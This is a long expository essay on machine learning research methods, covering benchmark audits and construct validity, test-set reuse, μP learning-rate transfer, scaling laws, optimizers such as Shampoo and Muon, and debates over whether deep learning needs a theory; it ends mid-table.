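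A comparison can also mislead because the rival method was badly tuned. *Winner's Curse?* (Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that Rahimi co-wrote a few months after his talk, reported that several groups had found missed improvements in earlier work in fast-moving areas. The improvements had been missed because nobody had run simple studies of hyperparameters or of a method's parts. In language modelling, for instance, the LSTM, a design from the 1990s, outperformed newer competitors once researchers tuned it properly. Sculley and colleagues complained that empirical studies had become challenges to be "won" instead of ways to gain insight.

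Later audits have found the same fault elsewhere, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two of them. McGreivy and Hakim found that 60 of 76 papers claiming to solve certain physics equations faster with machine learning than with ordinary numerical methods had understated how well the ordinary methods perform. Chandak and others re-examined seven papers that reported better reasoning in language models after reinforcement learning. They found that much of the reported improvement was not real, because the papers had scored the original models well below the results reported elsewhere.

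The largest recent audit covers graph learning, which deals with linked items such as web pages or the atoms in a molecule. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a significantly worse score than an earlier paper had published for the same method on the same data.

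That percentage probably overstates the problem. A paper with many results has many chances to fail, and Ritzert did not correct for this. If 20 of a paper's results had a counterpart elsewhere, and each had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of papers would fail by chance alone. The best published score is also partly luck, as the twenty equal methods illustrate. The size of the gaps is stronger evidence. In 38.5% of cases, replacing a method's score with the better published one at least halved its distance from the best known result on that dataset. In 57.3% of the papers that use Cornell, a small dataset of web pages, a plain network that ignores the links between pages can beat every graph method reported.

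Careful tuning can also confirm that a gain is real. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested claims that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. When they tuned each optimizer separately, the best ones were 1.4 times as fast on models with 100 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion, which suggested that the gain disappears as models grow. But *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reported a variant of Muon that kept a speedup of 20–30% at 1.2 billion weights, and its lead grew with longer training. The new result is more believable because it comes from the same demanding comparison that had lowered the earlier estimates.

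Details that authors leave out can matter as much as tuning. Khanna and Raff (2026), in *KNN Implementation Details Can Dramatically Change Performance*, studied programs that find the stored items most similar to a query. Choosing the wrong way to run a search made it up to 7.5 times slower, and the programs ranked differently depending on whether the queries were new or already in the database. Only 26% of the papers they surveyed distinguished between the two.

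### Do benchmarks measure what their names promise?

A fair comparison on a benchmark may still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if its scores are evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can measure directly, such as personality, and "reasoning" in a language model can't be measured directly either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two classic checks. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a "reasoning" score follows a vocabulary score as closely as it follows other reasoning scores, it may only measure the model's general quality.

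For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. That is a smaller share than the 32% of NIPS 2017 papers with confidence intervals, although the two audits counted slightly different things.

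A test can fail to measure the intended ability without anyone noticing. In an example from Bean and colleagues, students take the AIME competition without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score therefore doesn't predict how well it solves the same kind of problem with large numbers, on which language models did worse. Bean and colleagues recommend that test developers define the ability precisely, choose test items that represent it and check separately for skills that the test requires but isn't meant to measure, such as answering in a required format.

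More and more benchmarks use a language model as the judge because many tasks have no single correct answer. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 157 headline improvements from papers that rely on such judges. Only 60 could be converted to a common 0-to-5 scale, and these gains were about as large as the judges' measurement error. This estimate is rough because most of the 60 came from one-off grading schemes whose error the study did not measure, and only 17 comparisons were strictly like for like.

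### Why benchmarks worked anyway

Image recognition and language models improved enormously while researchers worked in this way, so the field's results are plainly not mostly noise, despite these faults. Nguyen points out that machine learning also has an advantage most sciences lack, because its experiments consist of code, data and models, which anyone can copy. But he separates two things that people call reproducibility. Running a method again may give similar numbers, yet the conclusion that it is the best method may fail as soon as someone changes the setting.

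Another reason to expect trouble is that machine learning researchers reuse test sets. Statisticians advise keeping a test set hidden and using it only once, but machine learning test sets are often public. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, whose test set has 10,000 images. This would be fairly harmless if researchers had fixed 15,000 models before seeing any scores, because the inequality behind the generalization bounds guarantees with 95% probability that every score would be within 2.6 percentage points of the model's true accuracy. But researchers look at earlier scores before they design the next model, so the guarantee no longer holds.

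An extreme case shows how a test score can mislead. Someone submits 10,000 sets of random guesses to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions and sees the score for each set. They reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote on each question. The vote will get about 79% of the test right, although it is built from random guesses and would score about 50% on new questions.

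In 2019 Recht, Rahimi's co-author on the alchemy talk, and three colleagues checked whether years of reuse had done this kind of damage. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. According to a summary by Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Gains on the old test set came with slightly larger gains on the new one, whereas the newest models should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images. The most likely reason for the drop is that the new images were a little harder.

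Fregonara and colleagues then deliberately broke the textbook rule. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. For each design, they tried 30 random settings at a time and chose the best either on separate validation data or on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores on every task, but usually by less than other sources of noise, such as how they had split the data. When they chose every design's settings on the test set, the ranking of the designs hardly changed. It is still unfair to compare one model tuned on the test set with others that were not. Trying 30 random settings also reuses the test set much less than years of competition do, so the rebuilt test sets are better evidence about the field as a whole.

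In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that people misunderstood what they were good for. Model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures don't, even when the datasets are similar. The order of models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but made of noisy web material and otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on ImageNot from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

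Part of the reason is probably that, as in the worked example, the luck of which items are in the test affects all the models in mostly the same way. Competition may also help. Hardt and Avrim Blum proved in 2015 that a leaderboard stays accurate through a huge number of entries if it announces a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. The trick with random guesses then fails, because almost no entry gets an informative reply. Real leaderboards show every score, but researchers mostly build on the winners and ignore the rest, which has a somewhat similar effect. This mechanism is plausible but not guaranteed to work, and Hardt himself writes that "we got away with it mostly by sheer luck".

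His account can be reconciled with the audits. On ImageNet, everyone used the same images and could look up everyone else's best score, so nobody could understate a rival's result. In the audits with the worst results, the researchers being audited had usually run the rival methods themselves. Ritzert's data fit this explanation, since understated scores were less common on a group of graph datasets that has a public leaderboard. The stable rankings also come mainly from models that differed by several points, so they don't support a claim that rests on a few tenths of a point.

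Hardt thinks language models have weakened the conditions that made rankings reliable. The models are trained on internet text, which may include material close to the test, so a worse model can score higher because its training prepared it better. He suggests training every model on the same task data just before the test, to even out the preparation. Developers also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to the list can then change the order at the top. Using language models as judges doesn't solve the problem for the most capable models. If the new model is at least as good as its judge, he writes, even the best statistical correction saves no more than half of the human labels.

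### Proposals for better experiments

The most common demand is for ablation studies, and Khanna and Raff's paper contains a good one. They switched off five programming shortcuts one at a time and found that only one had a consistent effect, the one that stops calculating a distance as soon as the item is clearly too far away. Removing it made no difference on data with 32 numbers per item, but the search took 1.31 times as long with 54 numbers and 1.49 times as long with 784. This pattern makes sense because there is more calculation to skip when each item has more numbers.

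Ablation studies can mislead when components have overlapping functions. If two components both keep a network's signals from growing too large, removing either one may change nothing, and a reader could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Ablation studies also provide little evidence about why a component works. Santurkar and colleagues learned more about batch normalization by adding noise to it than they could have by removing it.

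Other proposals guard against mistaking chance for a real effect. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which is about language models that train on their own output, recommends repeatedly measuring an unchanged model as a control, to see how much it appears to improve. It also recommends at least three training runs with different random seeds, and reports that the third run changed the finding in one of its own experiments.

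Király and colleagues want every claim that a method is better to include a formal statistical comparison. Herrmann and colleagues object to making such tests routine. They write that merely asking whether authors ran one is "close to the opposite of what we think is needed". They argue that the usual tests assume a random sample from some population, and that nobody can say what population CIFAR-10, ImageNet and three other popular datasets are a random sample of. Both sides are partly right. A confidence interval over the test items can show whether a gap on one dataset is larger than luck would produce, and there is little excuse for leaving it out. But a small p-value can't establish whether the gap will appear on other datasets, so researchers have to test that by replication.

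In *Rigor in AI* (2025), Alexandra Olteanu and colleagues argue that the field treats rigor too narrowly, as a question of method alone. They add five other kinds, which concern the background knowledge behind a project, the norms and values that shape it, the clarity of its concepts, how researchers report the work, and whether the evidence supports their interpretation. For example, the developers of a program meant to detect dishonesty from photographs of faces could use a large test set, ten random seeds and a careful ablation study, and the project would still rest on the unsupported premise that faces reveal dishonesty. However, reviewers can apply the longer list mechanically, and most of the new items are harder to check than whether error bars are missing.

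Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, argues that what counts as a contribution should change. A paper should start from an idea about how a system works, derive a "signature" that should be visible in real models if the idea is right, and describe an experiment designed to look for it. One of his examples is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two examples and their labels. The idea is that the network will then behave almost linearly between examples. The signature is that its outputs should change at a steady rate as one image gradually turns into another. A researcher can measure this on a small network without having to beat existing scores.

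He criticizes the demand for ever more ablations. He argues that when ablations don't test a prediction, later researchers can't build on the findings, and that only large laboratories can afford so many. He also complains of a "complexity premium", meaning that reviewers take large models and elaborate theory as signs of depth.

Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges several objections. One is that researchers can unconsciously design a targeted experiment to confirm an explanation they like, whereas a benchmark is harder to manipulate. He replies that explicit signatures and negative controls (cases where the idea predicts no effect) can make a targeted experiment at least as rigorous as a benchmark. Other objections are that unequal resources are a funding matter and should not affect standards of evidence, and that machine learning is engineering and should be judged by working systems.

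His own example suggests that this is harder than it sounds. He imagines a study of "topic inertia", the idea that the attention mechanism in language models makes them stick more closely to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. The signature is that the output becomes more similar to the prompt as the prompt gets longer, and the negative control is a simple recurrent network without attention. But a longer prompt also reveals more about its topic, so any competent model might stay closer to that topic. The simple network could fail to show the trend because it writes poorly, not because it lacks attention. A better control would be a recurrent network that writes as well as the models with attention, but training one could take much of the computing power that the proposal is meant to save.

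## Has theory changed how networks are built?

Theory's clearest practical success is μP, a recipe for scaling a network's initial weights and learning rates with its width. Theorists derived it by studying infinitely wide networks, and developers have since used it to choose settings for models too large to tune directly. How much credit the theory deserves depends on whether it came before the practice and whether someone could have found the recipe in a simpler way.

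### Networks of infinite width

The study of infinitely wide networks did not begin as an attempt to change how networks are built. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* traces it to Radford Neal, who showed in the 1990s that a Bayesian network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process, a well-understood statistical model, as the number of hidden units grows. Physicists often simplify a large system in the same way, by treating it as infinite. Simon and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which accurately describes real containers of gas.

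A network's behavior in the infinite-width limit depends on how its initial weights and learning rates change as it gets wider. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a linear network simple enough to work out by hand, with one input x, n hidden units and one output. The first layer multiplies x by the weights u₁ to uₙ. The second multiplies the results by the weights v₁ to vₙ and adds them up. Under the standard recipe, the weights start at random values, about 1 in size for each u and about 1/√n for each v. The random terms partly cancel, so the output is about as large as x.

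A step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θv to each u and θu to each v, where θ depends on the error. The output then grows by θ times the sum of the squared u's, which is about θn. With θ = 0.5, x = 1 and 10,000 hidden units, the output grows by about 5,000.

The obvious remedy is to divide the learning rate by n. The output then changes by about 0.5, which is reasonable, but each u changes by only 0.5 × 0.01/10,000, or 0.0000005. The features, which are the values the hidden units compute, therefore barely change from their random initial values. The network still learns because the effects of thousands of tiny changes add up in the output.

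Theorists call this the lazy regime. Because the weights hardly move, a linear approximation around their starting values describes all of training. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In the lazy limit this kernel stays constant, and training becomes a kernel method, like the support vector machines of the 1990s. Theorists can then predict the test error accurately. But real networks change their features, and Simon and colleagues note that the lazy theory often overestimates how many examples these networks need.

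The difference is visible in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

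Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that within a broad family of scaling rules, any rule under which training neither blows up nor stalls gives either a constant kernel or changing features, never both. They proposed μP (maximal update parametrization), which lets every layer's features change as much as possible. In the small example, μP starts each v at about 1/n instead of 1/√n, and uses a learning rate of n for the first layer and 1/n for the second. With 10,000 hidden units, each u changes by about 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.5 and the output changes by about 1, and neither change depends on n.

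### From width 256 to width 4,096

Developers of language models mostly train with Adam or AdamW, which need a different rule because they move every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. A hidden unit adds up one term for each of the n units in the layer before it. At the start the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Training changes the weights in ways that are correlated with the inputs they multiply, so the effects of these changes tend to have the same sign and their sum grows as n.

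With a learning rate of 0.004 and inputs of about 1, one step can change a hidden unit's sum by about 1.0 (256 × 0.004) at width 256. At width 4,096, the same rate could change it by about 16.4. Because the network is 16 times as wide, μP divides the rate by 16, to 0.00025, which brings the largest change back to about 1.0.

The rules differ between layers. The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each token and does not sum across the network's width, so its learning rate does not change as the network gets wider.

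| Layer | Initial weights at width 4,096, relative to width 256 | Adam learning rate at 256 | Adam learning rate at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Same size | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Hidden | 1/4 as large | 0.004 | 0.00025 |
| Output | 1/16 as large | 0.004 | 0.00025 |

The standard recipe uses one learning rate for all layers and widths, and makes the initial output weights only a quarter as large. μP also changes the attention mechanism, which compares pairs of vectors to decide which tokens are relevant to each other. Standard attention divides the comparison score by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, while μP divides it by d. The reasoning is the same, since training makes the vectors related and their products stop cancelling.

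In μTransfer, a developer sets up the large model with μP, tunes a narrow version, and copies the settings to the large model. The software applies the width factors.

### The experiments of 2022

Yang and colleagues trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 and confirmed that the best learning rate changes with width under the standard recipe. It shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192. With μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

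They then compared two ways of using a fixed amount of computation to tune a translation model with 40 million weights. They could try 5 settings on the model itself, or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. Over 25 repeats of each search, tuning the small version and transferring the settings with μP gave a median score of 35.33 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 35.00 for direct tuning. Copying settings from the small version without μP made the full-size model's training diverge.

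Their largest test used the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3. They tuned a model with width 256 and about 40 million weights, then transferred the settings to width 4,096. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The resulting model outperformed the published model of the same size overall and did about as well as one with 13 billion weights.

The size of that gain is uncertain. Yang and colleagues retrained the original model for a fairer comparison, but later discovered that the retrained version used a different attention design. They also had to train the μP model at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging. The μP model's loss on held-out text was 1.98, against 2.03 for the retrained original. Some of that gap may be due to these differences, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the new settings worked well than that the original ones were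 poor.

The order of events suggests that the theory led to the method. Yang and Hu published μP in 2020 and demonstrated it on word representations and on learning from a few examples, not on tuning. Microsoft's *µTransfer* describes the later experiments as a way to verify μP's practical advantage. Five of the ten researchers listed on the 2022 paper, *Tensor Programs V*, worked at OpenAI. But the 2020 theory covered only plain gradient descent. The 2022 paper derived the rules for Adam, the optimizer that mattered most, from the informal argument about sums, and the formal proof didn't appear until 2023, in Yang and Littwin's *Tensor Programs IVb*.

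The small model has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but not so wide that it already performs as well as the large one, or there would be no reason to train the large one. Yang and colleagues showed in experiments that such widths exist, but wrote that the theory did not explain why.

### Why transfer works at practical widths

In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) propose that the reduction in loss during training has two parts. One comes from a small number of directions in which networks of different widths behave alike, and largely determines the best hyperparameter settings. The other keeps improving as the network gets wider but has little effect on which settings are best. They found this pattern with both gradient descent and Adam. The first part tended to come from easy examples and the second from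 hard ones, which would explain how a small model can be good enough for tuning even though it performs much worse than a large one.

μP's main assumption, which its rule for hidden layers relies on, is that the effects of a weight change add up across the width much more than the effects of the weights themselves. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that this was true of their language models only very early in training. The difference then disappeared at every width they tested.

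They attribute the failure to the theory's assumption that a network is far wider than the number of examples in a batch. Their batches contained about a million tokens, while their layers had at most about 6,000 inputs. In a batch that large, most of an update comes from tokens unrelated to any given token, so the update's effects on that token partly cancel. A wide network's weights should then change by the same fraction at each step as a narrow network's, but μP prescribes a smaller fraction for the wide network.

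Transfer still works because weight decay undoes μP's reduction later in training, as Kosson and colleagues show. AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. This shrinking eventually balances the growth caused by updates. From then on, the fraction by which the weights change per step is proportional to √(ηλ).

With η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, the product ηλ is 0.0004. When μP lowers η to 0.00025 for a network 16 times as wide, the product drops to 0.000025, and the wide network's weights change by only a quarter of the intended fraction. Several groups had already found that transfer works better if λ rises as η falls. Here, raising λ to 1.6 restores the product to 0.0004, so μP reduces the steps only early in training, much as a warmup does by starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually.

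Kosson and colleagues tested this by leaving out μP's scaling and adding a warmup that started at a sixteenth of the normal learning rate and rose exponentially. Learning rates then transferred well, though training was slightly less stable at high rates. A longer version of the usual linear warmup worked less well. An engineer experimenting with warmups might have found much of the benefit without infinite-width theory.

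Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) reached a different conclusion about which part of μP matters in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. They identified four differences between μP and their version of the standard recipe and trained language models with all 16 combinations, at widths from 128 to 2,048. The embedding layer's learning rate accounted for most of the improvement in transfer. When they raised only that rate, the standard recipe transferred about as well as full μP. When they lowered it in μP, training became unstable. They call the full set of μP conditions "excessive", but they used only one random seed per setting and models of up to about a billion weights.

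Their standard recipe already divided every learning rate by the width, which is μP's rule for hidden layers. In the example, this would lower the embedding rate from 0.004 to 0.00025, and Kalra and Barkeshli found that lowering the embedding rate is the main mistake. Yang and colleagues had warned in 2022 that lowering all the rates would leave the word embeddings of wide models nearly untrained. The new experiment therefore supports one of μP's predictions while showing that other parts of μP matter less. It was unexpected that a layer that learns too slowly would make training unstable.

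The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Kosson and colleagues studied the scaling of the hidden layers and did not vary the embedding learning rate. Kalra and Barkeshli applied that scaling throughout, with weight decay that kept ηλ constant, and studied the other rules. Both found that the rules work for reasons the original derivation does not fully capture.

### How widely developers use μP

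Kosson and colleagues list several language models whose published recipes use a version of μP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. The evidence for the largest commercial models is less direct. Meta said it used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files suggest that xAI used μP for Grok-2, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the 2022 μP paper. The citation does not prove that OpenAI used μP, but it suggests that the work reached people who train such models.

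Developers also use μP outside language models. *Summer-22B* (2026), a report on a video model, describes transferring settings from 30 million to 1 billion weights, and from 1,000 to 100,000 training steps, "with minimal adjustment". *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls μP a notable achievement of modern theory.

But each new design can require a new derivation. In grouped-query attention, several attention units share some of their weights to save memory. To derive the rules for this design, Chickering, Wang and colleagues had to change how they measured the size of a weight matrix (*GQA-μP*, 2026). Theorists are still extending learning-rate transfer to other designs, as in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

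Instead of using μTransfer, developers can fit a curve to the best learning rates of small models. Zhou and colleagues did this and got slightly better results than with μTransfer. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that such curves need searches that take a lot of compute. A developer who already has the data for a curve may not need μP, while one who has only enough compute to tune a single small model has more reason to use it.

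### Scaling laws came from measurement

Developers also have to decide how large a model to train and on how much text. For this they rely on scaling laws, which researchers found by plotting the losses of many trained models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, reported that the loss of language models falls as a power law in model size, data and computing power. The most widely used formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it to the results of more than 400 models in 2022:

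loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data. Hoffmann's group estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

A developer can use the formula to compare two designs before training either. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. The last term is the largest avoidable part, so the model had too little data for its size. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly as much computation, and the formula gives a lower loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. DeepMind trained that model, called Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on most tests.

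For ten times the computing power, Kaplan's group had recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann's group recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. Kaplan's recommendation was poor even though the group's law fit its own data well. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to three details of the earlier experiments: Kaplan's group had left out the computation in the last layer, used a warmup that was too long for small models, and not tuned the optimizer separately for each size.

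Hoffmann's constants also needed revision. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a graph in the paper and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They also noted that error margins as narrow as the original ones would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs.

The old and new constants predict losses within 0.04 of each other for Gopher and Chinchilla, but they imply different designs. Under the old constants, the best model for Chinchilla's computing budget has about 40 billion weights and about 60 training tokens per weight. Under the new ones, it has about 73 billion weights and 18 tokens per weight, close to what DeepMind had built based on two other methods in the same paper.

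No theory would have settled this, because theorists have not agreed on where the exponents in scaling laws come from. Simon and colleagues list several explanations. One relates the exponents to the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Another relates them to power laws in the tasks themselves, with larger models learning rarer skills. The exponents may also depend on the architecture and optimizer. Simon and colleagues write that no framework can yet robustly predict them in realistic settings, though some recent work has made progress. Developers found scaling laws without deriving them from theory, and these laws have probably influenced spending on large models more than μP has.

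### The edge of stability and new optimizers

Research on the edge of stability also began with a measurement, in 2021, and the theory of central flows followed. The loss yx²/2, with two weights x and y, shows how swings can correct themselves when the curvature is near the threshold of 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The curvature in x is y. With a learning rate of 0.01 the threshold is 200, so at y = 201 each step multiplies x by −1.01 and the swings grow. But each step also lowers y by 0.005x². Once x swings as far as 10 from zero, y drops by 0.5 per step and soon falls below 200, and the swings shrink.

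Central flows have given researchers a better explanation of existing optimizers. Cohen and colleagues found that RMSProp, a predecessor of Adam, speeds up training partly by steering towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. This corrects the common view that RMSProp only adapts to the curvature it encounters. Simon and colleagues argue that theorists can now mostly replace full-batch gradient descent with a simpler flow that penalizes curvature. Unlike μP, this work has not yet changed how engineers train large models.

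Theory had a more direct part in the optimizer Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer developed from the convex theory behind AdaGrad and published in 2018. In its fullest form, AdaGrad tracks how the gradients of every pair of weights vary together. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, this would take a table of a trillion numbers. Shampoo replaces it with two tables of a million numbers each, one for the layer's rows and one for its columns. Its inventors proved that its regret on convex problems grows no faster than √T over T steps. In a 2024 competition for training algorithms, a version of Shampoo won its category by training about 28% faster than a tuned variant of Adam, a result the convex proof did not guarantee.

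Muon came from a mix of theory and experiment. The gradient for a layer is a matrix, which stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions. If those amounts are 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent changes the layer 100 times as much in one direction as in the other. Muon evens them out, so the layer changes about equally in both. In 2024, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed that the optimizer Shampoo does exactly this if it uses only the current gradient. Keller Jordan and colleagues turned the idea into a fast program later that year. They chose its numerical constants by experiment and tested it in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

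Researchers therefore used theory to choose what Muon should compute and experiments to find out whether it was worth computing. Simon and colleagues cite both optimizers as theoretically motivated, yet they write that it "remains fundamentally unclear" why some optimizers work better than others. Muon may reduce the need for μP. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon keeps the effects of weight changes steady throughout training, which would avoid the problem they found with AdamW.

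### The sceptics' case

In *Quick Paper Review*, his response to Simon and colleagues, Chan writes that this kind of research has mostly led to more research of the same kind, which explains already known phenomena. The deep learning engineers he has talked to say such theories have not been useful for language models. He accepts methods like μP as the notable exception, but says researchers could also have found them by experiment or from toy models.

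The network with one hidden layer supports his point about toy models. A few lines of algebra show both the problem and the remedy, and the argument for Adam requires little more than knowing when a sum grows as n and when it grows as √n. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out most of the rigor when they explained the rules to engineers. But this derivation comes from people who had already worked out the infinite limit and knew what they were looking for. Before that, they write, engineers guessed the settings of large models from small ones with "hit-or-miss" results. A simpler derivation was possible, but nobody seems to have found the full set of rules that way first.

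Chan's report about engineers is harder to assess, because he does not say how many he asked or where they work. It fits the published record apart from μP, which he sets aside. A commenter on his review found the failure informative, arguing that if a sophisticated theory of learning explains so little about leading models, the important complexity probably lies in the data. Chan replied that the random-label experiments had already suggested this in 2016. He added that toy models of superposition, the way a network stores more features than it has units, had been more productive than all of deep learning theory. They led to sparse autoencoders, which separate those features, and at least one leading laboratory uses a version of them in production.

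In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) object to theories that explain isolated curiosities. Their examples are double descent, the small trainable subnetworks that Frankle and Carbin called lottery tickets, and grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later starts to do well on new data. The three papers that made these famous had 7,272 citations by June 2025. Yet double descent generally does not appear in studies of how large models scale. Grokking occurs mostly on small artificial tasks, and finding a lottery ticket normally requires training the full network first, which defeats the purpose. Frankle has said that he no longer thinks people should research lottery tickets.

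Jeffares and van der Schaar invented an explanation to show how easily one can fit the data. They rounded the weights of trained networks, counted the prime numbers among them and found that the count tracked test performance in both double descent and grokking. The observation was correct, but giving a network more prime weights would not improve it. Jeffares and van der Schaar want theorists to use curiosities like these to test broad theories that also make predictions elsewhere. Double descent was useful in this way because it made researchers reconsider the textbook account of overfitting.

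μP does well by this standard. Its rules predict what will happen at widths nobody has tried, and Yang and colleagues used them on a model 168 times the size of the one they had tuned. Jeffares and van der Schaar also want researchers to estimate how useful a line of work will be before they pursue it. They admit that such estimates are noisy but think they are better than chance. The history of μP suggests using them cautiously. In the 1990s, few people would have expected Neal's study of infinitely wide Bayesian networks to help anyone set a learning rate, and it took more than twenty-five years to do so.

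## Does the field need a theory to keep advancing?

Even Chan counts μP as a practical success for theory, but one success does not show that machine learning needs a theory to keep advancing. Arguments about this often conflate three claims: that a theory of deep learning is possible, that it would be useful, and that progress will stall without it. In *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)*, a theorist who has had to defend the subject on the academic job market writes that questions about its value are "dramatically underspecified". Separating the three claims helps make those questions more specific.

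Simon and colleagues argue that a theory is possible and useful. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* expresses a strong suspicion that no full theory of deep learning exists. It argues that training a network is more like teaching a student a mathematical skill than fitting a statistical model, which makes a compact theory seem less likely.

The blog post *Defending Theory* (2025) argues that theory is useful across computer science. It responds to Micah Beck's argument that formal computer science may never predict practical systems the way physics predicts physical ones. The post grants that theory only approximates practice but says that engineers without it are "flying blind". For example, the designers of TCP, the internet's standard method for delivering data, allowed for failed connections because theorists had proved that nobody can build a completely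 reliable network from an unreliable one. The post concedes that theory has not kept up with generative AI, so engineers of critical systems must rely more on testing.

Hardly anyone argues that progress will stall without a theory. Simon and colleagues promise that a theory will bring faster training and less tuning, but they don't predict that progress will stop without one. Neither does LeCun, who argued in 2017 that invention usually comes before theory and later said that a theory would accelerate progress.

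### What learning mechanics would be

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen co-authors proposed the name "learning mechanics" for a theory of how networks train, modelled on the branches of physics that describe motion. Gradients move a network's weights through the space of possible values, much as forces move an object through physical space. The theory would predict overall quantities, such as the loss, without following every weight.

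Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Theorists can already describe infinitely wide networks. They have found simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws, and have worked out how some hyperparameters act, as with μP. Some simplified networks have exact solutions, and very different networks often end up behaving alike.

Solving a small network exactly can show how its design affects what it learns first. A network with two weights in a row, u and v, multiplies its input by a = uv, and training moves a toward s, the strength of the pattern to be learned. If u and v start out equal and the steps are very small, a grows at the rate 2a(s − a). Starting from a = 0.01, the network gets halfway to a pattern of strength 4 after 0.75 units of training time (the learning rate times the number of steps), and halfway to a pattern of strength 1 after 2.3 units.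 In a network with only one weight, a would grow at the rate s − a, and starting from zero it would get halfway to either pattern in the same time. So the second layer makes the network learn strong patterns well before weak ones.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that deep linear networks split into independent parts like this one, given suitable data and starting weights. Ordinary nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. The small model gives researchers a mechanism to look for in those networks, though it does not prove that the same mechanism is responsible.

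The evidence that networks end up alike is newer. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. When researchers gave the same noise to trained diffusion models with quite different designs, the models produced nearly identical images. As language models get better at language, their internal representations also become more like those of image models. If the design of a network hardly affects the result, a theory may be able to ignore most of the design. However, Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent convergence of representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

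They also set seven demands that a finished theory should meet.

| Demand | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fundamental | A starting point in the exact rules of training, with any temporary assumptions explained later |
| Mathematical | Unambiguous statements about quantities |
| Predictive | Claims that simple, repeatable experiments support |
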